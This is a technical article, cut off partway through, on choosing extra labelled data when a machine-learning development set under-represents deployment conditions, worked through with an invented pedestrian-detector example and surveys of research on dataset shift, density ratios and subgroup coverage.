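# Selecting extra labelled data where a development set is sparser than deployment

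## Development data, deployment data and the labelling problem

A supervised machine-learning model learns from labelled examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, that people have paired with the correct answer. Developers fit the model to most of these examples, test it on the rest, and then release it to work on unlabelled inputs. The test score is a good guide to later performance only if those inputs resemble the labelled ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call the assumption that training, test and run-time data all come from one distribution the closed-world assumption. This assumption often fails. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the examples of a camera company that wants to sell its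 pattern-recognition software for other cameras, and network-intrusion software built on four-year-old data.

One common mismatch is that some kinds of input are frequent in use but rare among the labelled examples. The model tends to make more errors on these inputs, and the test score is weak evidence of how well it handles them. Labelling more of these inputs would help. Inputs are usually easy to collect; for example, a car camera running at 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames in an hour. Labels are harder to get. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that correct answers for a clinical model's inputs after release are often late, costly or unavailable.

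Good labels also cost more than quick ones. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a safety method from the University of York, cites a study in which three retinal specialists labelled data first by majority vote and then by adjudicating their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels. A team with a fixed budget therefore has to decide which few inputs to label, how carefully, and what each label is for.

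### The terms, and a running example

Suppose a company has built a pedestrian detector for a car. The detector reports whether a camera frame contains a pedestrian, and an error is either a missed pedestrian or a report of one who isn't there. The team sorts frames into four groups by weather and time of day. The numbers below are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic short.

| Region | Share of deployment | Development labels | Share of development set | Training part | Test part | Density ratio | True error rate |
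|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 50% | 8,000 | 80% | 7,200 | 800 | 0.625 | 2% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 1,500 | 15% | 1,350 | 150 | 1.33 | 5% |
| Clear night | 20% | 450 | 4.5% | 405 | 45 | 4.44 | 10% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 50 | 0.5% | 45 | 5 | 20 | 30% |

The *development set* is all the labelled examples that the team uses to build and test the model before release, in this case 10,000 frames. The team uses nine tenths of them, the training part, to fit the model and tune its settings, and the remaining tenth, the test part, to test it. Usage varies in the literature, and in the AMLAS guidance "development data" means only the data for fitting and tuning, not the test data.

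The *deployment distribution* is the distribution of inputs that the model receives in use. No team can observe all of it, but a team can collect a *deployment sample*, a set of usually unlabelled inputs from use or, before release, from a stand-in such as test drives. The deployment shares in the table would come from such a sample, and for simplicity the team can treat them as exact.

A *region* is a part of the input space. It can be defined by recorded conditions, as in the table, by a cluster of similar inputs, or by nearness to a chosen point. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose a very similar weather-by-time grid for specifying where an automated vehicle will operate, with 40% of driving on fine days, 30% on fine nights, 20% on rainy days and 10% on rainy nights. Such grids grow quickly as conditions are added. An example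 in the AMLAS guidance combines 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. A four-region grid is coarse by comparison, and its "rainy night" region covers both drizzle under street lamps and a downpour on an unlit road.

*Density* measures how thickly examples lie around a point *x* in the input space. Write p_dev(x) for the density in the development set and p_dep(x) for the density in deployment. The *density ratio* is then

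w(x) = p_dep(x) / p_dev(x).

The average ratio over a region's development examples is the region's share of deployment divided by its share of the development set. Rainy nights make up 10% of deployment and 0.5% of the development set, so their ratio is 20. The ratio for clear days is 0.625. A *sparse region* has a smaller share of the development set than of deployment, so its ratio is above one. Three of the four regions are sparse, though rainy days only mildly. If a region has no development examples, its ratio has no finite value. Where the ratio is finite, a team can weight each old example by it, making it the *importance weight*, so that the development set matches deployment more closely.

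*Deployment error* is the model's average error over the deployment distribution. With q for a region's share of deployment and e for its error rate, it is the sum of q × e over the regions:

0.5 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 7%.

The team cannot do this sum because it does not know the true error rates in the last column. It has to estimate them from test labels, and it has only five labels for rainy nights.

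The *labelling budget* is the number of labels the team can still buy, or the money it has left for them. The *pool* is the set of unlabelled examples it chooses from, which may be the deployment sample or an older archive of recordings. The choice of pool makes a large difference even to the simplest policy, *random labelling*. A team that draws 200 frames at random can expect about 20 rainy-night frames from a deployment sample, but only one from an archive with the same make-up as the old development set. A claim that another method beats random labelling therefore means little unless the pool used for the random draws is known.

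### What has changed between development and use

More labels are the right remedy for some mismatches and useless for others. The usual classification starts from the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y, which has two factorisations:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

*Covariate shift* is a change in how often inputs occur, P(x), while the rule relating each input to its correct label, P(y | x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The pedestrian detector also faces covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues list sampling bias as one cause. Some data are too expensive or dangerous to collect, so parts of the distribution are sparse in both the training and test data.

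*Label shift*, or prior probability shift, is a change in how often each class occurs, P(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia predictor that was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and is still used during an outbreak. Far more patients now have pneumonia, but it looks the same on a chest X-ray as it did before.

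A *changed labelling rule*, also called concept shift or concept drift, is a change in P(y | x). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a radiology example in which a patchy pattern on a chest X-ray, once labelled bacterial pneumonia, might be labelled COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020.

*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) treats covariate shift as just a lack of data points, which more training data can fix where it is available. That is broadly right for the pedestrian detector, but the new data must come from the regions where the development set is sparse. Another 10,000 frames in the old proportions would add only 50 frames of rainy nights.

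Adding labels from the old conditions cannot correct for a changed labelling rule, because they would fit the model more firmly to answers that are now wrong. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) ranks this shift as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, since P(y | x) is what a supervised model is trained to estimate. If the car company started counting a person riding a scooter as a pedestrian, the team would have to label under the new rule and correct or discard the old frames that show scooters.

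A team cannot tell from unlabelled inputs alone which kind of shift has happened. Lipton and colleagues point out that the problem has no solution without some assumption about what stayed fixed. In their example, a predictor's only input is whether the patient has a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times and much stronger evidence in an epidemic. A team that assumed covariate shift would keep using the old probability of pneumonia given a cough, and would underestimate the disease during the epidemic. Dolin and colleagues add that teams usually cannot verify the covariate-shift assumption in practice without testing it explicitly. A few fresh labels from deployment are therefore worth having, even for a team that is confident in its assumption.

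The assumption is fairly safe for the pedestrian detector, because rain and darkness do not change what counts as a person. It is weakest on rainy nights, when the labeller may be unable to tell from the frame whether anyone is there.

The team's own choices can also break the covariate shift assumption. Storkey distinguishes selection that depends only on the input, which leaves ordinary covariate shift, from selection that depends on the label, which creates a bias that is harder to undo. Choosing frames by weather and hour is harmless in this sense, but keeping only the frames that contain a pedestrian selects by label. Developers sometimes select by label on purpose, discarding examples of a common class so that a rare one makes up more of the data. They must then correct the model's output probabilities for the changed class proportions.

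### Labels for training and labels for testing

A new label can be used to improve the model or to measure its performance. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act separates these uses. Training data are for fitting a system's learnable parameters, and testing data are for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.

The same label should not be used for both training and testing, because a model can reproduce the label of an example it has trained on without having learned anything that carries over to similar inputs. The AMLAS guidance notes that developers can always find some model that avoids a failure on one particular sample, but that model may still fail on the wider class the sample belongs to. If the team moves its five rainy-night test frames into the training set, the new model may well get all five right while its error on other rainy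 nights stays near 30%. The team would have added five training frames to its existing 45 and would have no test frames left to measure the error in that region.

Test labels can also leak into a model through its developers. A developer who studies the test failures and adjusts the model until they disappear has in effect trained on the test data, so the guidance calls for hiding the final test data from the developers. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe an arrangement in which developers have development data for building the model and internal test data for comparing candidates. A third set, the verification data, is collected independently and used only after the developers judge the model fit for release. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies this scheme to a research demonstrator of pedestrian emergency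 braking that runs in a simulator, and also calls for verification data that had no influence on training.

Targeted labelling gives a further reason to choose test examples separately from training examples. The most useful training examples are often those that are hard for the current model, and active learning, which uses the current model or data to choose examples, is often used to find them. An error rate measured on frames picked for their difficulty would be too high, and no one could tell by how much without knowing each frame's probability of selection. Test examples therefore need to be drawn at random with known probabilities. Cross-validation, which rotates examples between training and testing, does not solve this problem. It tests each model on labels that the model was not trained on, but the frames were still selected for their difficulty.

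There is less agreement on what the test data should contain. Kuwajima and colleagues want test data to reflect operating conditions accurately, while the AMLAS guidance calls for verification data that concentrate on difficult conditions and are meant to make the model fail. A sample that mirrors deployment is the natural choice for estimating deployment error, but hard cases are better for discovering how the model fails. A team that needs to do both should keep the two sets of labelled data separate, or at least record how it selected each example.

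Kuwajima and colleagues observe that developers usually split one collection into training and test sets, so the two resemble each other, but their relation to operational data remains unknown. The pedestrian team did this when it held out a tenth of every region, so its test set has the same gaps as its training set. The team has too few training and test labels for rainy nights, and must pay for both from its budget.

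Some developers are legally required to close such gaps. Under *Article 10* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as the intended purpose requires, take account of the setting in which the system is meant to be used. Providers must also identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The article sets no numerical threshold for when data are too sparse, so the people who build and assess the system have to decide.

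### The order of work

The team should first measure the gap by comparing the development set with a deployment sample, region by region. This needs no new labels and may show that the problem is not where the team expected. The next step is to reweight the existing labels, which takes almost no extra work and may be enough for regions that already have a fair number of examples. It is unlikely to be enough for rainy nights, where 45 training frames would have to represent a tenth of all driving.

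The team divides the labelling budget only after taking these measurements. It splits the budget between regions, and within each region between training and testing, before looking at individual frames. It then chooses the training and test examples by different rules. Finally, it retrains the model and checks the result on test labels that were not used in training or in any of these choices. If the error in some region is still too high, or the estimate is too rough to tell, the team goes back to the measurements with whatever budget is left.

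## Why sparse regions raise error and hide it

The effect of a sparse region on the test score follows from arithmetic, but its effect on learning depends on the problem and the model, and has exceptions.

### One model, two averages

We can calculate the pedestrian detector's average error under any set of shares the same way as its deployment error, by multiplying each region's share by its error rate and adding the results. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) start from this decomposition in *Representation Matters*, their study of how the make-up of a training set affects each group in it. The decomposition holds for any measure that averages over single examples, such as the error rate, but not for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which compares examples with each other. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

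With deployment shares, the result was 7.0%. With development shares, the same regional error rates give

0.8 × 2% + 0.15 × 5% + 0.045 × 10% + 0.005 × 30% = 2.95%.

The detector is the same in both sums, and only the shares differ. The contributions, in percentage points, are:

| Region | Error rate | Contribution to development error | Contribution to deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 2% | 1.60 | 1.00 |
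| Rainy day | 5% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Clear night | 10% | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| Rainy night | 30% | 0.15 | 3.00 |
| Total | | 2.95 | 7.00 |

Rainy nights account for 43% of the errors in deployment but only 5% of the errors the team can expect in its test. Of the roughly 30 errors expected on 1,000 test frames, one or two would come from rainy nights.

The wrong shares also distort the choice between models. Suppose one change to the detector halves the rainy-night error rate to 15%, and another cuts the clear-day rate from 2% to 1.5%. The rainy-night change lowers deployment error by 1.5 points, to 5.5%, but lowers expected test error by only 0.075 points. The clear-day change lowers deployment error by 0.25 points and expected test error by 0.4. A team that chooses by test error will tend to pick the clear-day change, even though it reduces deployment error by only a sixth as much.

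### What five test frames can show

The team could avoid this mistake if it knew the error rate in each region, but it has only five test frames for rainy nights. If the true error rate is 30%, the chance that the detector gets all five right is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

So about one time in six, the team will see a perfect score in its worst region. The other likely results are one error (36%) and two errors (31%), which the team would read as error rates of 20% and 40%. Even after a perfect score, the team could not rule out a true error rate of 45% at 95% confidence, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The 45 test frames for clear nights are far more informative, because with a true error rate of 10%, the chance of no errors among them is below 1%. Giving the five rainy-night frames their proper weight would correct the shares, but the result would depend heavily on five labels.

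Large benchmarks can also hide sparse regions. In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) examined models that predict how strongly a small molecule, or ligand, binds to a protein. Proteins fall into families with similar sequences, and public databases hold hundreds of structures for some families and only one for others. As a control, they trained a random forest that received only the protein. When they split the data at random, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.64 with the measured binding strengths. When they kept whole families out of training, the correlation fell to between 0.25 and 0.33. Much of the score on the random split therefore came from recognising the family, which doesn't help the model predict binding for a new family.

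The model's confidence is not a dependable warning either. In *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (Gu and Easwaran, 2019), a classifier predicted from a mobile robot's sensor readings whether the robot was turning sharply right. The training examples covered a small part of the input space. The classifier's accuracy was almost 100% on them and 66% on the test examples, yet its confidence stayed very high in areas where it had no training data.

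### Fewer neighbours, worse estimates

The nearest-neighbour method is the simplest way to see why a shortage of labels raises error. To classify a frame x, the method finds the k labelled frames most similar to it and averages their labels, with 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for none. It reports a pedestrian if the average is at least one half. The average estimates η(x), the true probability that a frame like x contains a pedestrian.

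Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, bound the error of this estimate by the sum of two terms:

|estimate − η(x)| ≤ |(1/k) Σ (Yᵢ − η(Xᵢ))| + (C/k) Σ distance(Xᵢ, x)^α.

Here X₁ to X_k are the neighbours and Y₁ to Y_k their labels. The left-hand term is the error from label noise, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. The right-hand term is the error from using frames that differ from x. The function η varies smoothly enough that its values at two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most C × r^α, where C and α are constants.

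In a dense region, the method can average over many close neighbours. In a sparse region, using only the few rainy-night frames makes the estimate noisy, while using more neighbours brings in dry nights and rainy days, where pedestrians look different.

The detector has 7,200 training frames for clear days and 45 for rainy nights, a ratio of 160 to 1. If both regions were squares of equal size in a two-dimensional feature space, with frames spread evenly, neighbouring rainy-night frames would be about 13 (√160) times as far apart as neighbouring clear-day frames. A neural network also has to infer outputs for inputs that fall between its labelled examples, though it does not search for neighbours, and it has less information where those examples are far apart.

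This argument depends on the number of labels in a region, whereas the density ratio depends on shares. If the development set were ten times as large with the same make-up, the ratio for rainy nights would still be 20, but there would be 450 rainy-night training frames and the detector would probably do better in those conditions. The count is therefore a better guide than the ratio to how much the model could learn about a region, though the ratio does show how badly the development set under-represents it.

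### What a development label is worth in deployment

Kpotufe and Martinet describe how thinly one distribution covers another with a single number, the *transfer exponent* γ. Take any point x that can occur in deployment and draw a ball of radius r around it. Let P_dev(B(x, r)) be the share of development inputs that fall in the ball, and P_dep(B(x, r)) the share of deployment inputs. The transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant C, above 0 and at most 1, satisfies

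P_dev(B(x, r)) ≥ C × (r/Δ)^γ × P_dep(B(x, r))

for essentially every such x and every radius r up to Δ, the diameter of the input space.

When γ is 0, the development share of a ball is at least a fixed fraction of the deployment share, however small the ball. This holds whenever the density ratio has an upper limit. When γ is 2, the guaranteed fraction falls to a quarter of its value each time the radius halves. In one of the paper's examples, deployment inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, while the development density is proportional to |x|^γ, which is zero at the midpoint. The density ratio has no upper limit in this example, but γ is still finite. γ is infinite if deployment inputs occur where there are no development inputs.

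The exponent γ also depends on which inputs are used for development and which for deployment. If development inputs fill a cube and deployment inputs lie on a flat sheet inside it, γ is 1, the difference between their dimensions. If the two are swapped, γ is infinite, because most of the cube is not near the sheet.

For the pedestrian detector, γ is 0 if the frames within each region are distributed the same way in development and deployment, because the density ratio then never exceeds 20. If the density of rainy-night development frames falls towards zero as the rain gets heavier, γ may be positive. If deployment includes rainy, unlit roads and no development frame is close to them, γ is infinite.

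Kpotufe and Martinet use γ to bound the *excess error*, the amount by which a classifier's deployment error exceeds that of the best possible classifier. Write n_dev and n_dep for the numbers of labels from development and deployment, and d for the dimension of the deployment inputs. In their near-uniform regime, where deployment inputs cover their range fairly evenly, the worst-case excess error is of order

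(n_dev^(d₀/(d₀ + γ/α)) + n_dep)^(−(β+1)/d₀), with d₀ = 2 + d/α.

The parameter β is larger when fewer inputs are close calls. The upper bound comes from a nearest-neighbour classifier with a suitable k. The lower bound applies to every method, provided αβ is at most d. The two bounds match up to constants, so no method can improve on this rate for all problems of this kind.

The term with n_dev converts development labels into an equivalent number of deployment labels. With smoothness α = 1 and dimension d = 2, d₀ is 4 and the exponent on n_dev is 4/(4 + γ). The table applies this to a million development labels. It also gives the effect of adding 10,000 deployment labels when β = 0, which means making no assumption about how many inputs are close calls.

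| γ | Exponent on n_dev | Deployment labels that a million development labels are worth | Fall in the error rate formula from 10,000 added deployment labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 16% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1,000 | 45% |

These figures leave out constants, which can matter a great deal. The detector may well have a γ of 0, but its constant C is then 1/20. Its 9,000 training frames include 45 from rainy nights, as many as the team could expect in 450 frames drawn from deployment.

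The lower bound holds even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so in the worst case unlimited unlabelled footage does not improve the rate at which error falls, and the team must still buy labels. Unlabelled inputs can help the team decide which labels to buy, and the same paper gives a procedure that requests deployment labels only where development labels are too sparse.

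### Experiments on regional sample size

The theory covers the worst case among problems where the learner knows little except that η varies smoothly. In experiments on real data, the effect of sample size has varied widely.

Rolf and colleagues split each of five datasets into two groups and varied the groups' shares of the training set while keeping its total size fixed. One task was to classify small photographs of animals and vehicles, the two groups, by whether the subject moves by air or on land. The average loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. Each group's loss roughly halved with every fourfold increase in its own examples, and the total number of examples had little effect. For book ratings, online-course certificates and incomes, the average loss depended much less on the mix. On a collection of skin-lesion images, leaving out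 the largest contributing study, which supplied 7,401 of 16,965 training images and contained only benign lesions, raised the AUC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

Large recent models also do worse where they have less training data. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a speech-recognition system for more than 1,600 languages. A one-billion-parameter version, trained on the labelled speech in its original proportions, got 26.4% of characters wrong in languages with less than 10 hours of labelled speech, 8.1% in languages with 10 to 50 hours, and 6.8% in languages with more. Drawing equally from all languages and sources during training lowered the error in the scarcest group to 21.1%, still more than three times the error in either of the other groups.

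The same work shows that a region can look well covered when it is not. Some models were trained on a single source that included every language in the test data but had little variety in its recordings. Their error rates on three other speech collections were about two to three times those of a model trained on all the sources. A count of labels by language would have missed this gap, just as a count of rainy-night frames could miss the unlit roads.

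*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) takes image models trained on captioned pictures and plots their accuracy on each object category against how often the training captions mention it. Accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold increase in mentions brings a similar gain. But some frequent categories still have low accuracy, so models can also do poorly in dense regions.

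Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues found that predictions from Nesso-1, a recent model of protein–ligand binding, correlated more strongly with measured binding strength in protein families with more known structures. The correlation rose from about 0.1 in families with one known structure to about 0.5 in those with more than 300. Family size was still linked to error after they adjusted for protein length, year of publication, similarity between ligands and several other factors. Simple models not trained on the test family showed no such rise. In families with at most five structures, one of these models, a random forest, outperformed Nesso-1, with a correlation of 0.41 against 0.32.

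Such comparisons alone cannot show that a shortage of data caused the errors, because rare inputs may also be harder. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues checked for this with smina, which places a ligand in a protein using a fixed scoring formula and does not learn from the family being tested. Smina succeeded on 62% of proteins from single-structure families and 86% of those from large families, so the sparse families were harder even for a method that extra examples could not improve. DiffDock-L, which does learn from data, succeeded on 18% and 54% respectively. Its gap was wider than smina's, but difficulty could account for a large part of it.

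The pedestrian detector's errors probably have the same mixture of causes. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025), which presents a driving dataset for estimating distances from camera images, reports visibly worse estimates at night and in bad weather. Those conditions also left fewer reference measurements for checking the estimates. Some of the detector's 30% error on rainy nights comes from having only 45 training frames, and some from darkness, glare and water on the lens. More labels can reduce the error caused by the shortage of training frames, but they won't help when a frame does not show whether a person is there.

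### When few examples are enough

A sparse region can have a low error rate if the model can apply what it learned elsewhere. This is clearest when the true rule is simple and its form is known. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) study *well-specified* models, in which some setting of the parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and labels. They prove that, for these models, ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting on development data alone is the best possible method, up to a constant factor. The result does not require a limit on the density ratio.

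Their bound on the excess loss is proportional to Tr(I_dep × I_dev⁻¹)/n. The matrices I_dev and I_dep are the Fisher information under each input distribution, which measures how much information an example gives about the parameters. Suppose the label equals b times x plus random noise, and only b is unknown. The trace is then the average of x² in deployment divided by its average in development. If every development example has x near 1 and every deployment input has x near 3, the ratio is about 9, so the team would need about nine times as many labels as it would if it sampled from deployment. Even with no labels near x = 3, the excess loss would still fall in proportion to 1/n. By Kpotufe and Martinet's measure, γ is infinite and the case is hopeless. The results differ because their bounds assume only smoothness, whereas the modeller here knows that the relation is a straight line.

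A large model's flexibility is a weak reason to trust a detector on rainy nights, although Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. Their bound applies only above a minimum sample size that grows with the number of parameters, and the training set for a large network may never reach it. A flexible network can also fit the clear-day frames in many ways that give different predictions on rainy nights. If the model is misspecified, the guarantee for plain maximum likelihood no longer holds.

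Sparsity also matters less along features that have little bearing on the label. Gu and Easwaran therefore gave more weight to important features when they divided the feature space into boxes and scored each box by its density of training examples. Among a neural network's high-confidence predictions, accuracy in breast-cancer diagnosis was 91.6% in the denser boxes and 82.1% in the sparsest. On a robot task the gap was much smaller, 93.0% against 91.8%, and average confidence was equal in the two groups. They add that density is informative only if the model neither overfits nor underfits, since a model that always gives the same answer does equally badly however many examples it was trained on.

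In some fields, other warning signs predict error better than distance from the training data. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, tested seven models that predict the joint structure of a protein and its ligand. They took 25 predictions for each case and measured how closely these agreed. Agreement separated correct from incorrect top predictions with an average AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.757 for a standard confidence score. It also did better than three measures of similarity to the training data. However, a model can return the same wrong structure every time, so agreement does not guarantee accuracy.

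Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of labels a sparse region needs. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, Zolkepli (2026) fine-tuned speech models on 50 languages with little recorded data. With just 25 labelled clips per language, one model's character error rate fell from 60.9% to 39.3%. In the main experiments, which used up to 1,000 clips per language, models of the same design trained from random weights ended with error rates at least 60 points higher than the pretrained ones. Pretraining did not remove the need for labels, however. On the 12 languages that were not on any model's list of supported languages, every model had an error rate of at least 46% before fine-tuning, and the best reached 11.7% afterwards.

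Sometimes the model lacks information that better inputs can supply. Boltz-2, another model in the tests by Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, placed the ligand correctly for 2% of proteins from single-structure families and 66% of those from large families. When they also supplied an alignment of related protein sequences, success rose to 46% in the single-structure families and stayed at 66% in the large ones. Language models have a similar weakness on questions that few of their training documents cover. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that retrieving a relevant document when the question is asked largely makes up for it. An infrared camera might reduce the detector's errors on rainy nights more than extra labels would.

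Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict which sparse regions need their own labels. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, they fine-tuned models on datasets of fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was as accurate on older patients after training on none of them as after training only on them. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source. Neither a group's share of the original training data nor the original model's accuracy on that group predicted how much the group's share of the fine-tuning data would matter.

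The best predictor was the distance between groups in the pretrained model's internal features, among examples with the same label. Alloula and colleagues measure this distance by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. They prove that if this distance is at most ε for each label, and fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged, changing the mix of groups can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. In a controlled test, a network classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Its accuracy dropped sharply on digits missing from its fine-tuning data, but not on digits in a colour missing from that data.

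The pattern also held for two radiology models pretrained on more than a million images each. Balancing the fine-tuning data by sex or ethnicity had little effect. Balancing by the type or angle of the X-ray, which separated the features more, raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points. Weather and darkness change the image itself in a similar way, so rainy nights are likely to need their own labels.

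The pedestrian team could check this by comparing the detector's features for rainy-night frames with those for other frames, separately for frames with and without a pedestrian. But the measured distance between the two sets of features tends to be too high when a group is small, and Alloula and colleagues caution that their own estimates may be unreliable for a dataset whose smallest group had 60 examples. The team has 50 labelled rainy-night frames in total, so it would need more labels before relying on the result.

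## Finding where development data are too sparse

The team can look for sparse regions before it buys any labels, because the density ratio depends only on inputs. The team needs a deployment sample, a description of each input (its *representation*), and a way to compare the sample with the development set. The representation is the most important choice. If it is the same for rainy and dry conditions, no comparison method can detect that the development set has too few rainy inputs.

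### Getting a deployment sample

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) ranks, for aviation, the sources developers can use to work out how a condition is distributed. Developers use real-world data if they have them, and otherwise data from representative simulations. Without either, they assume a distribution on physical grounds, or fall back on expert judgement and existing standards. If they have none of these, they flag the condition as undefined and investigate further. They also document where each distribution came from, so that an assessor can check it.

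Logs from an earlier product contain only what the equipment recorded. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, note that data gathered in operation are typically partial and imperfect, for physical, timing and financial reasons. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, report an extreme case from one of the 16 practitioners they interviewed, who worked with crash data from vehicle fleets. The most severe crashes destroy the recording hardware, so a team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important tenth, which in this practitioner's account makes up 95% of fatal accidents. Collecting more logs of the same kind would not fill this gap. Rules for saving data cause milder versions of the same problem. If the cars save only frames in which the old detector reported a pedestrian,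 the logs will leave out the pedestrians it missed.

A limited trial can record all the sensor data from its cars, but it covers only a few cars in a few places over a few weeks. A summer trial in a dry city will include hardly any rainy nights, and test drivers may stay at home in a storm.

The team can also run the new model beside the existing system, giving it live inputs but no control, so its errors put nobody at risk. The inputs still depend on the existing system and the people who use it. If drivers switch the system off in heavy rain and the recording stops with it, the sample will contain little heavy rain. The inputs may also change once the new model takes over, because a car that brakes earlier will record pedestrians from different distances.

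Developers can specify operating conditions in writing before any car has driven. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) explains two terms from the standard ISO 34503. The *operational design domain* is the conditions in which the system is designed to work safely, and the *target operational domain* is the real conditions it may meet. The two can differ, so a specification of the design domain may omit conditions that occur in use. Hodge and colleagues add that the environment may be underspecified or even unknown at design time.

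Specifications often give ranges without frequencies. In the method from *Does the dataset meet your expectations?* (Parthasarathy and Johansson, 2020), engineers write down the distribution they expect in a data set, but only the limits of each range are strict. Within those limits the distribution is even, which is an arbitrary simplification. Engineers can use this kind of specification to find that a development set has no rainy nights, but not to tell whether 0.5% rainy nights is too few.

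Privacy rules can remove part of any sample. One practitioner interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues accepts language-model training data only if they pass every legal check, and another noted that people can demand deletion of their data under the EU's data protection law. Refusals and deletions spread evenly across regions just make the sample smaller, but if they cluster in certain residential districts, those districts will look rarer than they are. Removing location data would prevent the team from separating lit roads from unlit ones, and blurring faces changes some of the pixels the detector relies on. A car could instead count frames by region on board and send back only the counts, which are enough for a weather-by-time grid but not for methods that need the images.

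The team can check any of these samples against outside statistics. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues suggest national traffic surveys and weather archives as sources of baseline frequencies. If the weather service recorded rain in 30% of the hours people drive and only 10% of the sample's frames show rain, the sample underrepresents rain. The team can use such records to correct the overall share of rain, but not to recover the kinds of rain the sample missed.

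### Counting by recorded condition

The simplest comparison sorts development and deployment inputs into the same regions, then divides each region's share of one set by its share of the other. This method produced the density ratios for the pedestrian detector. It is easy to explain and check, but its results depend on which conditions the team recorded and whether the team examined them in combination.

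Looking at conditions one at a time can hide a serious gap. In deployment, 30% of frames come from nights and 30% from rain. Suppose another company's development set has the same two totals, but with this make-up:

| Region | Share of deployment | Share of the other company's set |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 50% | 40% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 30% |
| Clear night | 20% | 30% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 0% |

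Checking weather alone or time alone would show a perfect match, although the set contains no rainy nights. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the overall frequency of a visual concept is a weighted average of its frequencies within each class, so very different patterns can produce the same overall figure. The pedestrian team's own set shows a weaker form of the effect, with a density ratio of 1.9 for rain and 6 for night, but 20 for rain at night.

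Checking every combination of every condition soon becomes impossible. As a compromise, software testers check that their tests include every combination of two or three conditions, because most software failures depend on only a few conditions at once. The share of these combinations that the tests include is called *combinatorial coverage*. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the measure with four yes-or-no settings. These form six pairs, and each pair can take four values, which makes 24 combinations. The paper's four example tests include 19 of them, so coverage is 19/24, or 79%. Large test sets can have gaps too, and nearly 7,500 tests written by engineering judgement for a NASA spacecraft project still left out some pairs.

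Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the measure to compare one machine-learning data set with another. For combinations of t conditions, in the form used by Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, it is

coverage difference = (combinations in the deployment sample but not in the development set) / (combinations in the deployment sample).

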